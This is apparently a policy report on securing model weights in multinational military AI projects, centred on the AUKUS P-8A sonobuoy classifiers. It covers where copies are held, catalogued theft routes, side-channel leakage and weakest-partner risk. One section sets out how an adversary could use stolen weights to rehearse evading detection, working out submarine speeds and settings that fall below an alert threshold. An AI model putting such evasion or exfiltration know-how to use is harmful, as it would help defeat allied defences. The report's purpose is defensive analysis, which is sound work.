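# Protecting algorithms and model weights in multinational defence AI projects

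## What allies share when they share a military AI system

A multinational defence AI project is a programme in which two or more states build, train or operate a military system that uses machine learning. Such systems find vehicles in drone footage, steer uncrewed boats, or sort the sounds that undersea sensors pick up. Each depends on a trained model, stored as computer files that contain its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the files can run the model. A state working alone has to guard them in its own laboratories and on its own equipment, but states working together also rely on the cyber defences of every ally and company with a copy, and those defences vary a great deal. In this report, a *partner* is a participating state or a contractor that works for it, and a *holder* is any partner or agency that has a full copy of the weights.

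The best-documented public example comes from AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed in 2021. Its first "pillar" is a plan to equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers other advanced technology, including AI. One product of the second pillar is a group of models that analyse data from sonobuoys, which are floating sensors dropped into the sea by aircraft. They listen for submarines and radio what they pick up to the crew. All three countries hunt submarines with the same aircraft, the Boeing P-8A Poseidon. According to a 2024 Breaking Defense article republished by the Australian Naval Institute, the United States had 120 of them, Australia 12 and the United Kingdom nine.

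### The parts of an AI system

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, distinguishes seven components of the AI supply chain: training data, testing data, the model itself, its architecture, its weights, and two kinds of software that connect a model to its users. The sonobuoy case serves as an example, but the three governments have not published the design of their models, so the details here are illustrative.

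Training data would be recordings of underwater sound with labels attached: this one is a diesel submarine, this one a trawler, this one a whale. Test data are recordings that the developers keep back, so that they can check the model on sounds it has never processed. The architecture is the layout of the calculation, meaning how many layers it has and how numbers flow from one to the next. The weights are the numbers inside that layout. In notation, the model computes

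*y* = *f*(*x*; *w*)

where *x* is the input (a few seconds of sound), *f* is the architecture, *w* is the weights, and *y* is the output, perhaps a probability for each type of vessel. Training looks for the weights that make the average error over *n* labelled examples as small as possible:

minimise over *w*: (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*; *w*), *tᵢ*)

Here *tᵢ* is the correct label for recording *xᵢ*, and *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. The training program starts with arbitrary weights. It then compares the model's answers with the labels and shifts each weight slightly to lower the penalty, repeating these two steps many times.

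Once trained, the model can run without the recordings. It requires only the weights, the architecture and running code, which loads the weights, converts raw sound into the form the model expects and passes the result to a display. An interface is the software through which people or other programs send inputs and collect outputs. Sherman lists two kinds: the application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs query a model, and the software development kit, which is ready-made code for building a model into an application.

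Sherman also gives the example of a scientist who downloads a public architecture and trains two copies of it on different data. The two models behave differently because their weights differ. A thief who obtained only the architecture would therefore have little of the finished system.

Defence officials mostly say "algorithm" where engineers would say "model". Strictly, an algorithm is a procedure, such as the training routine above, and textbooks describe many of them in full. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) uses both words for the same P-8A software, sometimes in the same paragraph. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official who ran AUKUS work day to day, spoke of a "trilateral algorithm" in the Breaking Defense article. These officials mean the trained model that turns the system's inputs into outputs, which consists of weights, architecture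 and running code. From here on, "the model" means all three together.

### How the sonobuoy models reached the aircraft

On 2 December 2023, the three AUKUS defence ministers said that their countries had demonstrated common AI algorithms and would deploy them on several systems, including the P-8A, to process data from each nation's sonobuoys (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement*, 2023). On 15 December, Dstl (2023), the British defence ministry's research laboratory, added that UK-provided algorithms had recently processed data aboard US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. Dstl's statement does not make clear whether the software was permanently installed or on trial.

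Breaking Defense expected the three countries to field the software before the end of 2024, and Horowitz said it was moving into the P-8 programme. In March 2025 the partners tested new versions against each other at Black Widow, a US Navy exercise. The software was first deployed on an Australian P-8A in July 2025, during Exercise Talisman Sabre, as the Australian Department of Defence confirms in its overview of AUKUS trials.

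Britain is behind its partners in using AI on its own P-8 aircraft. On 2 June 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, listed algorithms for the three nations' P-8s among the results of the AI work. A member of Parliament then asked whether AI had yet gone onto Royal Air Force P-8s. The responsible minister, Pollard (2026), in *Boeing P-8*, replied on 10 June that there were plans to fly the algorithms on British aircraft "in the future", which strongly suggests that this had not yet happened. Until then, he said, Britain benefits from data, insights and operational lessons from its partners' use of the software.

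Britain supplied algorithms in 2023 but had apparently still not flown them on its own P-8s by mid-2026, while at least one ally had. Officials now describe the models as a joint product of all three countries, so it is unclear how much of the 2023 British software remains in the version that flew in Australia. If some of it does, its security already depends on how well other governments protect their aircraft and ground stations.

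### Data, weights, hosted access and outputs

"Sharing AI" can mean four quite different transfers, and the risk to the supplier depends heavily on which one takes place.

A partner can receive data, such as sonobuoy recordings. Sharing these recordings is a serious concession even among close allies. According to the Breaking Defense article, they reveal what a country's sensors can detect, where it has placed them, and which vessels it is following. A partner with enough labelled recordings can also train its own model.

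A partner can receive a full copy of the weights, the architecture and the code that runs the model. It can then use the model on an aircraft far from any data link, without telling the supplier. It can also copy, study or retrain the model, and the supplier has no sure way of getting the files back. AUKUS partners have made transfers of this kind. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) described a trial at Upavon airfield in England in April 2023 in which the three countries exchanged AI models, used them on each other's uncrewed aircraft, and retrained models in flight.

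Under hosted access, the partner sends inputs and receives outputs while the weights stay on another party's machines. Commercial AI companies sell access to their models this way through APIs. In one of Sherman's examples, a medical student uploads batches of clinical images to an external model and downloads the answers without possessing the model. A P-8A crew could in principle do the same with sonobuoy recordings, but it would need a working link to the host, which would receive the recordings.

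Finally, a partner can receive only finished outputs, such as a report that a submarine was at a certain place at a certain time, without being able to query the model. The "insights" that Pollard says Britain gets from its allies' flights look like outputs of this kind, while the "data" he mentions alongside them belongs with the first kind of transfer. Britain very probably has copies of the weights too, because it helped develop the models. One partner in a project can therefore receive several kinds of transfer at once.

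Under the long-standing rule of originator control, a state that receives information may pass it on only with the consent of the state that supplied it. If the United States supplied Britain with a set of recordings, Britain would need American consent before giving them to a third country or, depending on the terms, to a new contractor.

The rule is simple to apply to a recording with one owner but harder to apply to a model trained on recordings from three countries, because training blends every example into the same weights and no separate part of the model holds one country's data. Horowitz acknowledged in 2024 that the partners were still working out who would own the data and the development rights in jointly developed technology. American arms-export rules add further conditions.

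### Where copies can lie

The P-8A models go through roughly the same stages as any other model. Public statements show who was involved at some stages, while at others the location of a copy is inferred from how such software works.

**Collection and labelling.** Each country's aircraft record sound from its own sonobuoys, and analysts label the recordings. The finished models are publicly known to process data from all three countries' buoys. It is reasonable to infer that recordings also crossed borders for training, because Michael Moore, the Australian project lead, credited the results to the best data and expertise from across the partnership. The partners could instead have used federated learning, in which each country trains on its own recordings and sends only model updates to be combined. They have not said publicly which they chose. No weights exist at this stage, but an ally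 or a labelling contractor may already hold the recordings.

**Training.** Dstl says its staff worked with British companies, which it does not name, and with colleagues in the United States and Australia. Any team that trains a model has its weights, and training programs normally save intermediate versions, so each team that did so probably has many copies of different ages on its computers and backups. It is not public how many of the teams trained models rather than supplying data or advice.

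**Testing.** The March 2025 trial compared several versions, so more than one set of weights was in use around a single exercise. These countries have long tested on foreign ranges. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, counted eleven states, including Australia and Britain, that had bilateral test agreements with the United States, and a further programme that joins those three countries with Canada and New Zealand. The bilateral agreements let one country pay to use another's facilities. She recommended them for AI, partly because a system that performs predictably in an unfamiliar setting gives allies better grounds to trust it. However, a model tested on an ally's computers leaves a copy there unless someone reliably deletes it. Visitors can avoid this security risk by bringing their own machines and taking them home.

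The public record of installation is unusually detailed for Australia. The Department of Defence credits the navy, the air force, the Defence Science and Technology Group, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, the acquisition organisation and the two partner nations, and says that a navy branch led the accelerated development. They may not all have held the weights, but whoever loaded the software onto the aircraft did, at least briefly. In the United States, the move into the P-8 programme presumably brought in that programme's offices and some of its contractors.

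**Operation.** Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who leads on responsible AI at the Australian air force's innovation unit, said that the AI ran live within the aircraft's own systems. The weights were therefore almost certainly on board, and the public evidence for this copy is stronger than for any other in the chain. The number of aircraft that carry the model today is not public. If all three countries equipped their whole fleets at the 2024 sizes, there would be 141 copies on aircraft, plus any in spares and ground equipment.

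Submarines and their noise change, so a model of this kind needs regular retraining. The UK Ministry of Defence says the partners have built early versions of an "AUKUS AI Toolbox" for rapidly training, retraining and sharing models, and have tried them at a British army experiment. The ministry does not say whether the P-8A models will use the toolbox.

A separate American system suggests how updating might work in the field. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes SensorMAX, a Lockheed Martin product that the US Navy tried near Hawaii in July 2026. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, and the data went to a ground station. When a new target turned up, operators there labelled its sound, retrained the model on it, and sent back a small update packet over an encrypted link. Lockheed Martin says each retraining cycle takes under five minutes. A small packet would be enough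 only if the aircraft already had the rest of the model on board. The ground station, probably at a forward base, would need the current weights and recordings of the newest targets. If AUKUS adopts something similar, each country that runs such a station will have another site to protect, and every cycle will leave behind an older version of the model that somebody has to track or erase.

### Other shared projects

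The P-8A models involve only one type of aircraft and three countries with a long history of sharing intelligence. The Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies arrangement, which the same countries signed in 2024, spreads models across far more equipment, including small drones, which are much easier to lose over hostile ground than a patrol aircraft. *AUKUS* (Pollard, 2026) lists among the arrangement's aims joint development of autonomous and AI-enabled technology and better interoperability between the three forces. The UK government has described a trial under this work in which several drones from each nation flew in the same airspace while a joint team retrained the AI and loaded it onto them.

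On 30 May 2026 the three AUKUS defence ministers announced the newest project, which they called the first "signature project" of the pact's second pillar. It will develop payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, meaning the sensors, weapons and other equipment they carry. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Pillar II Signature Project* sets out two phases. Each country first develops its own payloads that fit the other two countries' vehicles, and the three then develop payloads jointly. Delivery starts in 2027. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*, Britain will lead on three payloads: an imaging sonar, a deployable anti-submarine sensor and a "non-kinetic effector", a device that acts on a target without striking it.

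The announcements describe hardware and do not mention trained models. But the British payloads are supposed to detect and classify underwater threats, as the P-8A models do, and a trained model is now the usual way to do this. A British model could therefore go to sea in an uncrewed American or Australian vehicle, and an adversary who recovered the vehicle would have the payload and any weights stored in it.

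## Whether the model is the most valuable and most exposed part

An adversary who pulled a vehicle running the model out of the sea would get its sonar, motors and radio as well as the model's weights. The case for worrying most about the weights is that they are both valuable and exposed. They are valuable because they contain the results of what a project spent on data, computing and expertise, a thief can use them at once, and an enemy can study them to learn what the system misses. They are exposed because they are a computer file that someone can copy without removing the original, and nobody can recall the copies.

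*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024), sets out much of this case and describes the weights as an AI developer's "crown jewels". But the paper is about the largest commercial language models. Several of its reasons apply differently to a small model that sorts sonar contacts aboard an aircraft, and a couple do not apply.

### What a thief gains

Making a large language model takes far more resources than running a stolen one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and GPT-4's training data is rumoured to exceed 10 terabytes. A thief with the weights needs only the architecture, which may be possible to work out from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about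 750 words), so a stolen GPT-4 would produce a million words for less than seven dollars.

The gap is narrower for a military classifier. A network with 25 million weights, a common size for image recognition, trains in days on one well-equipped server, so computing is a trivial part of its cost. The weights mostly condense recordings that ships and aircraft gathered over years, and the judgement of the analysts who labelled them. The AUKUS partners have not said how large their P-8A models are, but a model that has to run live on an aircraft is likely to be far closer to this size than to GPT-4's.

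How readily a thief can use stolen weights also depends on the model. Anyone can put questions to a stolen language model, but a stolen sonobuoy model needs sound in the format that allied buoys produce, and its developers presumably trained it to find the submarines that most worry the allies. The navy that owns those submarines has little reason to use the model on patrol, but a very good reason to find out when it fails.

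### Rehearsing evasion with a stolen copy

Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, argued that attackers who know more about the underlying model will probably find more ways to exploit it, possibly including ways to fool its detection. In one of her examples of evasion, an attacker alters drone imagery to hide a mobile missile launcher.

The mathematics is that of training turned round. Training keeps the recordings fixed and adjusts the weights *w*. Evasion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input *x*:

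minimise over *δ*: *p*(*x* + *δ*; *w*), with the size of *δ* at most *ε*

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to "submarine", *x* is a recording of the submarine, *δ* is a change to the sound, and *ε* is the largest change the attacker can make. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which small change lowers *p* fastest, instead of having to find one by trial and error.

A submarine's crew can change the boat's speed, its depth and the machinery it runs, but cannot add chosen numbers to a recording on somebody else's aircraft, so a realistic rehearsal would be fairly crude. The navy records its own boat at several speeds and with different pumps running, mixes in the background noise of the waters where it expects to patrol, and runs the results through the stolen model. Suppose the model raises an alert whenever *p* exceeds 0.7, and the boat scores 0.9 at ten knots,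 0.75 at seven, and 0.4 at five with one pump off. The navy now has a candidate procedure for getting past the buoys. If it had experimented on the real system instead, each failure would have revealed the submarine and given the allies another recording to train on.

The same copy helps an enemy work out what the sensors can and cannot detect. The navy can increase the background noise until the alert stops, which gives it a rough estimate of the range at which a real buoy would lose the boat. The model's output categories show which vessels its developers taught it to tell apart, and a missing category suggests a gap. Saltini adds that attackers may be able to infer classified training data from a model, though this would normally recover fragments or general properties rather than the whole archive.

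It is hard to say how much all this would help an enemy in practice. Saltini's argument is not backed by measurements. Simulated sea noise differs from real sea noise, and a P-8A crew can use radar and listen for themselves as well as use the model. An enemy without a stolen copy could also train a substitute to rehearse against, since inputs that fool one model often fool others trained for the same task. A stolen copy removes much of the guesswork because it makes the same errors as the fielded system. The enemy should benefit most where a drone or weapon acts on the model's output and nobody checks it.

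### How easily the file can leave

The minimum time to transfer a model's weights is the number of weights times the number of bits per weight, divided by the connection speed. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 25 million weights takes up 50 megabytes, and a language model with 70 billion takes up 140 gigabytes. RAND estimates that the largest commercial models take up terabytes.

| Model file | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 kilobit per second |
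|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 50 MB | 0.4 seconds | under 7 minutes | under 5 days |
| 70-billion-weight language model, 140 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days | 35 years |
| Very large commercial model, 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 3 months | 250 years |

RAND assumed that the size of frontier models makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. For its stricter protection levels, it recommended hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. At a limit of one megabit per second, a thief would need three months to copy a one-terabyte model. For the classifier to take as long, the limit would have to be 50 bits per second, which is too slow for almost any useful work.

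The classifier's small size also makes it easier to leak through side channels, which are physical traces such as a processor's power consumption or radio emissions. According to RAND, many consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way because the files are so large and the channels so slow. But a channel that carried one kilobit per second would leak the classifier within a working week. Real side channels may be slower, and an attacker usually needs equipment close by.

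Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit. To run the model, however, an ordinary computer has to decrypt them into its working memory, where an intruder with enough control of the machine can read them. In January 2024 researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors that let one program read another program's data in graphics memory, possibly including weights. A thief who has the hardware can also freeze the memory chips with liquid nitrogen and recover what they still hold. Confidential computing reduces this risk by running software in a hardware-protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production use.

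Large weight files are harder to steal without trace than is often claimed. On a monitored network, 140 gigabytes leaving overnight should set off an alarm, whereas a 50-megabyte transfer looks like someone sending a slide presentation. An intruder who can also write to the file may prefer to alter it and leave it in place. Kallberg, a research scientist at the US Army Cyber Institute, warned that discovering a compromised target-acquisition system can take significant time.

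The safest premise in either argument is that nobody can recall a stolen file. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. But nobody can recall a stolen archive of recordings either, so this premise gives no reason to rank weights above data.

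RAND thinks weights are easier to protect than the other parts. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Few people need to read the weights directly, because most can work through an interface that returns only the model's answers. This argument is convincing for a model in a data centre but much less so for the P-8A, where the weights have to fly with the aircraft while the training recordings can stay at home.

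### The known routes to the weights

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to steal weights or get closer to them, and sorted them into nine categories. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND included a vector if it found a successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was emerging and likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that are not public. The examples below all come from RAND's appendix.

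| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Intruders got into LastPass, a password manager, through media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for over two years. |
| Misusing genuine logins | 4 | An attacker broke into Uber in 2022 by tricking staff with targeted messages. |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened its products. |
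| Going round the main defences | 3 | In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick with confidential security plans in the street. |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Attackers slipped a malicious package into a pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models. |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that travel on USB devices to computers with no network connection. |
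| Physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders at a Japanese bank in London. |
| Suppliers | 3 | Attackers entered the US government's personnel office with a login they had stolen from a subcontractor. |
| Human intelligence | 5 | US authorities arrested two Navy sailors in 2023 on charges of passing sensitive military information to China for bribes. |

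Most of these cases concern secrets other than models, such as passwords, bank accounts or personnel files. They are good evidence that the techniques work against careful organisations, but weaker evidence about how often anyone uses them to steal models. The AI-specific category includes copying a model's behaviour through repeated queries, and the experts disagreed widely about how practical that is.

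RAND also scored how feasible each route is for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, assuming the victim is an average technology company with basic security. Eight routes were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but open to one or both of the two strongest. A defence ministry should do better than the average company, but isolating a network from the internet gives less assurance than it might seem to. Many networks for Secret and Top Secret material automatically test whether they can reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks.

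The main addition since then is a catalogue for a different target. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, also for RAND, listed 44 routes to the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. They carried over most of the 2024 routes and added six:

- recruiting or exploiting former employees
- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
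- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a finished model leaks secrets when triggered

They also reported that security staff at AI companies increasingly worry about internal AI tools. A coding assistant with access to a whole codebase may show an engineer material from a compartment he isn't allowed to access. Defence contractors that use such assistants have the same problem.

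Watching a screen or chatting to a former employee may well reveal a password or the name of the person who has the backup, but it will not reveal the weights themselves, because nobody can memorise 25 million numbers.

### Data as the scarcer asset

*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, observed that developing military AI takes so much data and so many resources that allies find it hard to share the burden. If the need for data holds allies back, it presumably holds rivals back too. A stolen model is one product of a labelled archive, which can also train the model's successors. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, notes that some now call data the new "munition".

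RAND set data aside partly because commercial developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it, so they do not have exclusive control of it. Recordings of a rival's newest submarine are not public or for sale. For a specialised military model, I expect most developers would rather give up the weights than the data archive, since they could use the archive to retrain the model in days.

The archive is much easier to keep at home, though, because it doesn't need to be on an aircraft. It is also bulky. A thousand hours of sound from one sensor, recorded at CD sampling rate, takes up about 320 gigabytes, more than 6,000 times the size of the classifier. And a rival who wants to evade the system this year can learn how more quickly from the weights than from raw recordings. He would first have to train his own model on the recordings, and it might not make the same mistakes.

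### Retraining and the age of a stolen copy

A stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the owner keeps retraining the original. If a retraining cycle takes under five minutes, as Lockheed Martin says of its SensorMAX system, the fielded model could differ from the stolen one within a day.

How far an updated model differs from a stolen copy matters more than how often it is updated. An update that adds one new submarine may leave the model's other weaknesses almost unchanged, and retraining cannot help a buoy pick up a sound too faint for its microphone. An enemy's knowledge of exact alert thresholds should go out of date much sooner than its knowledge of the sensor's limits. Frequent updates also create more files to steal, and an intruder who stays on the network can take the next version. Partners in a shared project may not all update together, so an ally six months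 behind could still be using the model the enemy has practised against.

### Open models and what tuning adds

Several companies, including China's DeepSeek, publish the weights of capable general-purpose models for anyone to download. These open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by months rather than years, so a thief gains less by stealing a general model. The cost of catching up also falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate held, a training run that cost $78 million would cost about $10 million two years later, assuming the price of computing stayed the same.

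None of this helps a rival who wants a model tuned on classified material, because nobody publishes one. But tuning can make the theft easier, because a common method leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a separate file, often less than one per cent of the model's size. If a ministry tunes a public 70-billion-weight model this way and the changes amount to 0.2 per cent of the weights, a thief needs to steal only 280 megabytes and can legally download the rest.

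### People as the weak point

Kunertova's study for the Atlantic Council and NATO's chief scientist drew on expert interviews and a closed workshop in Washington. It found that people were the most vulnerable element of military AI, followed by data and algorithms, with computing power the least vulnerable. The experts and participants named four likely kinds of attack: blinding sensors, confusing algorithms with misleading data, cutting undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' private laboratories, which is the only one of the four that is a way to steal a model.

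These opinions cover attacks of every kind, including attempts to disrupt a system, so they are not a direct ranking of what a thief would take. The RAND studies of theft support the same conclusion. The experts in the 2024 study agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and participants in the workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently gave human intelligence the highest priority.

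An attacker can bribe an engineer to take the weights, so it makes little sense to rank people against weights. But the finding does change where money should be spent, because better encryption does not stop an engineer who has permission to decrypt. Some of the experts in RAND's 2024 study thought that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

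People also know training methods that the model file does not fully contain. A stolen model gives immediate capability, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it, but a stolen training method can improve every later model and may be worth more than any one of them, if the thief has the data, computing power and engineers to apply it. A major rival has all three, while a smaller state or an armed group would usually gain more from the finished weights.

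### Which military models fit the claim

The claim fits best where a project trains a small model on secret data and installs it on many aircraft, vehicles or weapons. The P-8A models probably fit this description. Their training recordings are likely to be worth more to the partners, but the weights are more useful to an enemy who wants to avoid detection soon, and they are more exposed because they go to places where the recordings don't need to go. The claim is even stronger for small drones, which are easier to lose and may act with less human checking.

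A large language model that a ministry has tuned on classified documents and runs on a few guarded servers is valuable but less exposed, provided that the ministry protects the small file of changes as carefully as the full model. An unmodified open-weight model that staff use for translation is not valuable and does not need to be kept secret, but the documents they feed into it matter far more. While a specialised model is still in the laboratory and the recordings are on the same servers, the recordings are the better target for a thief with enough time.

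## Why an attacker goes for the weakest partner

Every holder of a shared model has the same file, so a thief needs to break into only one of them and will probably choose the one with the poorest defences. Lin-Greenberg made an early version of this argument in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that rivals will recognise that allies protect their networks and data to different standards, and may therefore target data in the states where access is easier. Konaev and Chahal (2021) made a similar point in *The Path of Least Resistance*. They considered shared databases particularly vulnerable to disruption, manipulation and theft, partly because countries differ in how well they secure their networks.

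Both works are about data, and in that passage Lin-Greenberg was worried about data poisoning, in which a rival corrupts the training data so that the finished model makes mistakes. For theft, though, the argument fits weights better than data, because every copy of the weights is complete, while an ally's archive may contain only its own recordings. For tampering, the argument fits data better. A false recording from one ally can spoil a model that all of them use, but altered weights at one ally's ground station affect only that ally's aircraft, unless the ally passes the altered file on.

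### How risk adds up across holders

Suppose that holder *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of losing the model to an intruder in any one year. Suppose also that the risks are independent, which means that a breach at one holder makes a breach at another no more or less likely. The probability that every holder keeps its copy safe is then the product of their separate chances of doing so, and the probability *P* that at least one copy gets out is

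*P* = 1 − Π(1 − *pᵢ*)

If four holders of a model each have a 2% annual risk of losing it and a fifth has a 20% risk, the probability that all five get through the year safely is 0.98⁴ × 0.80, or about 0.74, so the risk of losing the model is 26%. These risks are illustrative, because governments do not publish such figures. If the same risks continued for ten years, the chance of at least one loss would be 95%.

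An attacker who can mount only one serious operation succeeds 5.6% of the time if they pick a holder at random, and 20% of the time if they know which holder is weak. The table compares the attacker who knows the weak holder with one who has the resources to try all five.

| Arrangement | Risk if the attacker tries every holder | Risk if the attacker tries only the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Four holders at 2%, one at 20% | 26% | 20% |
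| Half the risk at the four strong holders | 23% | 20% |
| Half the risk at the weak holder | 17% | 10% |
| No copy at the weak holder | 8% | 2% |

Halving the risk at four well-protected holders would probably cost far more than halving it at one badly protected holder. It would also give less protection against the first attacker and none against the second.

A large group can also be at high risk even if it has no weak member. NATO has 32 members. If each held the model and had a 2% chance of losing it in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be 48%, nearly twice the risk for the five holders with a weak partner among them. If one of the 32 had a 20% risk instead, the total would be 57%. Halving that member's risk would lower the total to 52%, while halving the risk at the other 31 would lower it to 41%.

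With these figures, if there are at least twelve ordinary holders, improving all of them does more than improving the weak one. A project between three countries could easily reach that number, because laboratories, programme offices and contractors can all be holders. Concentrating on the weakest partner makes sense for a project with a handful of copies, but in a larger one the number of copies deserves at least as much attention.

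### Shared flaws and connected networks

Breaches are rarely independent in practice. Allies buy the same operating systems, firewalls and email servers, so one newly discovered flaw can expose several of them in the same week. Suppose that the five holders have their separate risks as before, plus a probability *q* of 5% a year that a flaw in common software opens all of them at once:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*) Π(1 − *pᵢ*)

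The risk rises from 26% to 30%. Removing the weak partner's copy now reduces it to 12% instead of 8%, because the strong partners use the flawed software too.

If each holder's total risk stays the same, however, correlation between breaches makes theft less likely, because it lowers the chance that at least one breach occurs. If 32 holders each had a 2% risk and were always breached together or not at all, the group's risk would be 2%, compared with 48% if breaches were independent. A thief also gains little from a second copy of the same file. Correlation is much worse for sabotage, because an intruder who got into every holder at once could disable or alter the model across the whole alliance.

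Networks that connect partners create another kind of dependence. A partner with no copy of the model may still have a login to a shared server, or a data link that another partner's firewall allows. If the weak partner has a 20% chance of a breach, and an intruder there has a one-in-four chance of reaching a partner that has a copy, that route adds a risk of 5%. The total risk is then 12% again, even without the weak partner's copy. Removing that copy lowers the risk to 8% only if the connection is removed too.

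### Why the weak partner spends too little

Partners set their own security budgets, and each mainly counts its own losses. Suppose that theft of the model would cost the five partners $500 million in total, for retraining, equipment changes and lost military advantage, and that the weak partner would bear 5% of this, or $25 million. Security work costing $5 million a year would cut that partner's risk from 20% to 10%, and so lower the chance of losing the model by about nine percentage points. That reduction is worth $46 million a year to the group but only $2.3 million to the partner that pays for it, so a finance ministry that looks only at its own budget would reject the work.

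The incentive gets weaker as the group grows. The benefit to partner *i* of reducing its own risk by Δ*pᵢ* is

Δ*pᵢ* × Π(1 − *pⱼ*) × *Lᵢ*

where the product covers all the other holders and *Lᵢ* is the partner's own loss. With four other holders at 2%, each percentage point of improvement at the weak partner lowers the group's risk by 0.92 points. With 31 others it does so by only 0.53 points, because somebody else is fairly likely to lose the model anyway.

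The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the weakest-link problem its standard form in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined an island where each inhabitant builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the protection *X* that everyone gets is the height of the lowest dike:

*X* = min(*x₁*, …, *xₙ*)

Economists usually assume that contributions to a common good add up, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Hirshleifer found that people fall short by less on an island where each resident builds one section of the dike, because no other section can make up for a low one. This is less reassuring when the islanders have very different amounts to lose, since someone with little to protect will build a low section and the neighbours then have no reason to build theirs higher.

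Hal Varian applied the same reasoning to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). When reliability depends on the least effort anyone makes, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everybody. If it depends on total effort instead, the party with the highest ratio does the work and the others free-ride. In a defence project, the party with the lowest ratio is likely to be a small subcontractor, or a state that contributed little to the model and does not expect to fight the enemy the model was built for.

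Hirshleifer's formula does not fit a shared model exactly. A strong partner that lets its defences weaken adds to the group's risk even if another partner is weaker, so strong partners still have some reason to improve.

NATO's policy seems designed for cases where security depends on the allies' total effort. According to the Atlantic Council's *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges*, NATO helps its members build their own cyber security rather than providing it for them, to prevent "free riding in cyberspace". This makes sense where a strong ally could otherwise do a lazy one's work, but if one member's poor defences endanger a shared model, letting that member catch up at its own pace leaves the others exposed. The weak member need not be a small country. The Atlantic Council counts the Netherlands and Estonia among the smaller allies with robust cyber capabilities, and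 says Estonia developed its own mainly in response to threats from Russia.

In the example above, the other four partners would gain about $44 million a year from the improvement, so paying the $5 million themselves would be well worth it. But the weak partner may not want foreigners inside its networks, as happened in Japan.

### Breaches at allies and their contractors

In the best-documented case of an attacker using a weak contractor, an intruder got into the network of an Australian aerospace engineering company in July 2016. The company had about 50 employees and was four levels down the chain of defence subcontractors, according to National Law Review. iTnews reported that it lost 30 gigabytes of documents on projects including the F-35 fighter and the P-8, together with detailed designs of Australian navy ships.

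The Australian government's cyber security centre, ACSC (2017), did not name the company but described the intrusion. The intruder exploited an internet-facing server, used administrators' logins to move through the network, and installed webshells, which are small scripts that let someone control a server remotely. Shaikh, in *Secret Data on Australian Fighter Jets and Navy Ships Stolen*, wrote that an unnamed partner organisation alerted the Australian Signals Directorate in November, about four months after the break-in. The intruder was still active then. Investigators suspected a state or a similarly capable group but had not publicly identified it when the details came out in October 2017. Christopher Pyne, the responsible minister, said the data were commercially sensitive but not classified, according to First 5000's *Adelaide defence firm hacked for F35 data*.

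ACSC wrote that attackers often target defence contractors to get information that would be hard to get from better-protected government networks, or to use the contractors' trusted connections to enter those networks. It also expected attackers to look increasingly for "softer targets" as government defences improved. This is the closest to official confirmation of the weakest-link argument, but it is an agency's judgement, not a count of attacks, and ACSC admitted that it had limited visibility of what sophisticated attackers do. Government networks were also frequent targets. In the year to June 2017, the Australian Signals Directorate responded to 671 incidents on them that it considered serious enough to need an operational response.

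The fix was probably cheap. ACSC said that eight basic measures would have prevented or limited every compromise the directorate had investigated in the preceding several years. A company of 50 people has less to lose from a stolen P-8 document than the navies that fly the aircraft, and may never have weighed the navies' loss against the cost of the fix.

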